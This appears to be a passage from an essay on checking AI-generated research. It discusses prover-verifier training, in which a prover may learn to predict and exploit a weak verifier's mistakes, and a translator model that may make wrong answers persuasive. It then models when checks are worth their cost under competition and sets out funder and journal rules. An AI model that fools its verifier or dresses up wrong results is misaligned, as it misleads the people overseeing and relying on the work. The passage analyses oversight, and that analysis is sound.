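The choice of verifier mattered too. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation was too weak, and training became unstable. One with as much computation as the prover did not become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that poorly chosen settings caused these failures, but they also suspect that a very weak verifier may be unable to check the work at all, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

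The researchers also thought they might have overestimated the tax, because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. Kim and Lee separated these jobs by training one model, the solver, only to get the right answer, and another, the translator, to rewrite the solution so that a weak verifier could check it. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and the translated solutions scored 56.9%. A single model trained to do both jobs scored 22.3%.

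So the tax may be avoidable, but the evidence is weak. The models were small and old, and nobody tested whether people found the translations easier to check. Kim and Lee add that their single model may have done badly partly because it could not reason before writing its proof. The translator also has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, which was 43% of the time. Its training discourages it from making wrong answers convincing, but a hurried reader might still believe them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that most work in this area either uses checking to train a model or assumes that the checker makes no mistakes.

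### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a claim is true, d the detection probability, h the harm that a false claim would do, and c the cost of the check. If catching a false claim prevents all of the harm, and the check never rejects a true claim, the check is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × d × h > c

With p = 0.7, d = 0.8 and h = 10, the benefit is 0.3 × 0.8 × 10 = 2.4, so a check that costs 1 is worth running. But suppose the developer bears only a quarter of the harm, and the rest falls on customers and on researchers who build on the result. The developer counts a benefit of only 0.6 and skips the check. It would have to bear at least 42% of the harm for the check to be worth running.

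If the check's cost fell from 1 to 0.5, the developer would run it even while still bearing only a quarter of the harm. But a formal proof costs about $1,950, so formalising a theorem that is 90% likely to be true is worthwhile only if a mistake would do at least $19,500 of harm, even if Lean catches every error. Few mistakes in minor theorems could do that much harm, but a mistake in a lemma that a hundred other papers rely on might. For the same theorem, an AI review that costs $0.30 and catches 40% of false claims is worthwhile if a mistake would do at least $7.50 of harm, before counting the cost of false alarms.

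### What rivals change

Checking also takes time, and a rival may publish or deploy first. Suppose being second would cost the developer 2, raising the total cost of the check from 1 to 3. That is more than the full benefit of 2.4, so even a developer that bore all the harm would skip the check. If every developer had to run the same check, none would fall behind by checking, and the cost would return to 1.

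| Harm the developer bears | Who has to check | Benefit it counts | Cost | Worth it to the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | This developer only | 2.4 | 3 | No |
| Half | Every developer | 1.2 | 1 | Yes |
| A quarter | Every developer | 0.6 | 1 | No |

The last row matters because a developer that gains nothing from a compulsory check has a reason to choose the weakest version the rule allows.

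A developer that requires strict checks could fall further behind its rivals if AI systems do much of the research that goes into their successors. If it waits for every result to pass, it would start its next project later than a rival that doesn't wait. It would also give up what it could have learned from questions that no artifact can settle.

Laboratories already favour checkable tasks because these give a clean training signal. A company that trains a model to write Lean has to build the checker anyway, so requiring finished research to pass it adds little cost. Checks may also help a company compete, since an agent that builds on a false result wastes computing power on all the work that follows.

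This shared interest is limited, because a laboratory can get a clean training signal without producing anything that outsiders can check. In the OpenAI experiment, every problem had a known answer, and training on those answers alone produced the solutions that people found hardest to judge. Competition gives laboratories much more reason to run checks that improve their models than to pay for readable explanations, complete logs or an expert to compare a Lean statement with the paper.

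### What funders, journals and common rules could change

Funders could pay for the checks. In the example, a grant covering half the cost would be enough to get the developer that bears a quarter of the harm to run the check. Funders could also pay for work that no single developer has much reason to do. Meta released its formalised textbook for anyone to use, so competitors can build on it for free, and each has a reason to wait for somebody else to formalise the next one. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues describe a similar benefit for research papers. Once somebody has formalised a cited paper, its theorem can replace the axiom Theo assumed, although a person still has to confirm the two statements match.

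A journal that acts alone may lose authors to less demanding journals. If a field's leading journals adopt the same rule together, authors have fewer alternatives. But a rule can also shift the checking to someone else. In October 2025, the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv began requiring survey articles to pass peer review first, because AI had made them so quick to write. This reduces the work for arXiv's moderators but leaves the checking to journals and conferences. Ma cites a report that AI had generated 21% of the reviews at one major AI conference.

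A common rule among laboratories would have to cover most serious competitors, or those outside it would gain while the others were delayed. It would also do little about paper mills, which can use cheaper models and benefit from any system that rewards plausible papers.

Funders could also make developers bear more of the harm, such as by taking back a grant if the result turns out to be false. In the example, raising the developer's share from a quarter to a half would make the check worthwhile if rivals had to check too. But if the penalty applies only when somebody finds the error, the developer can also avoid it by making errors harder to find. So the funder would still have to require an artifact before paying.
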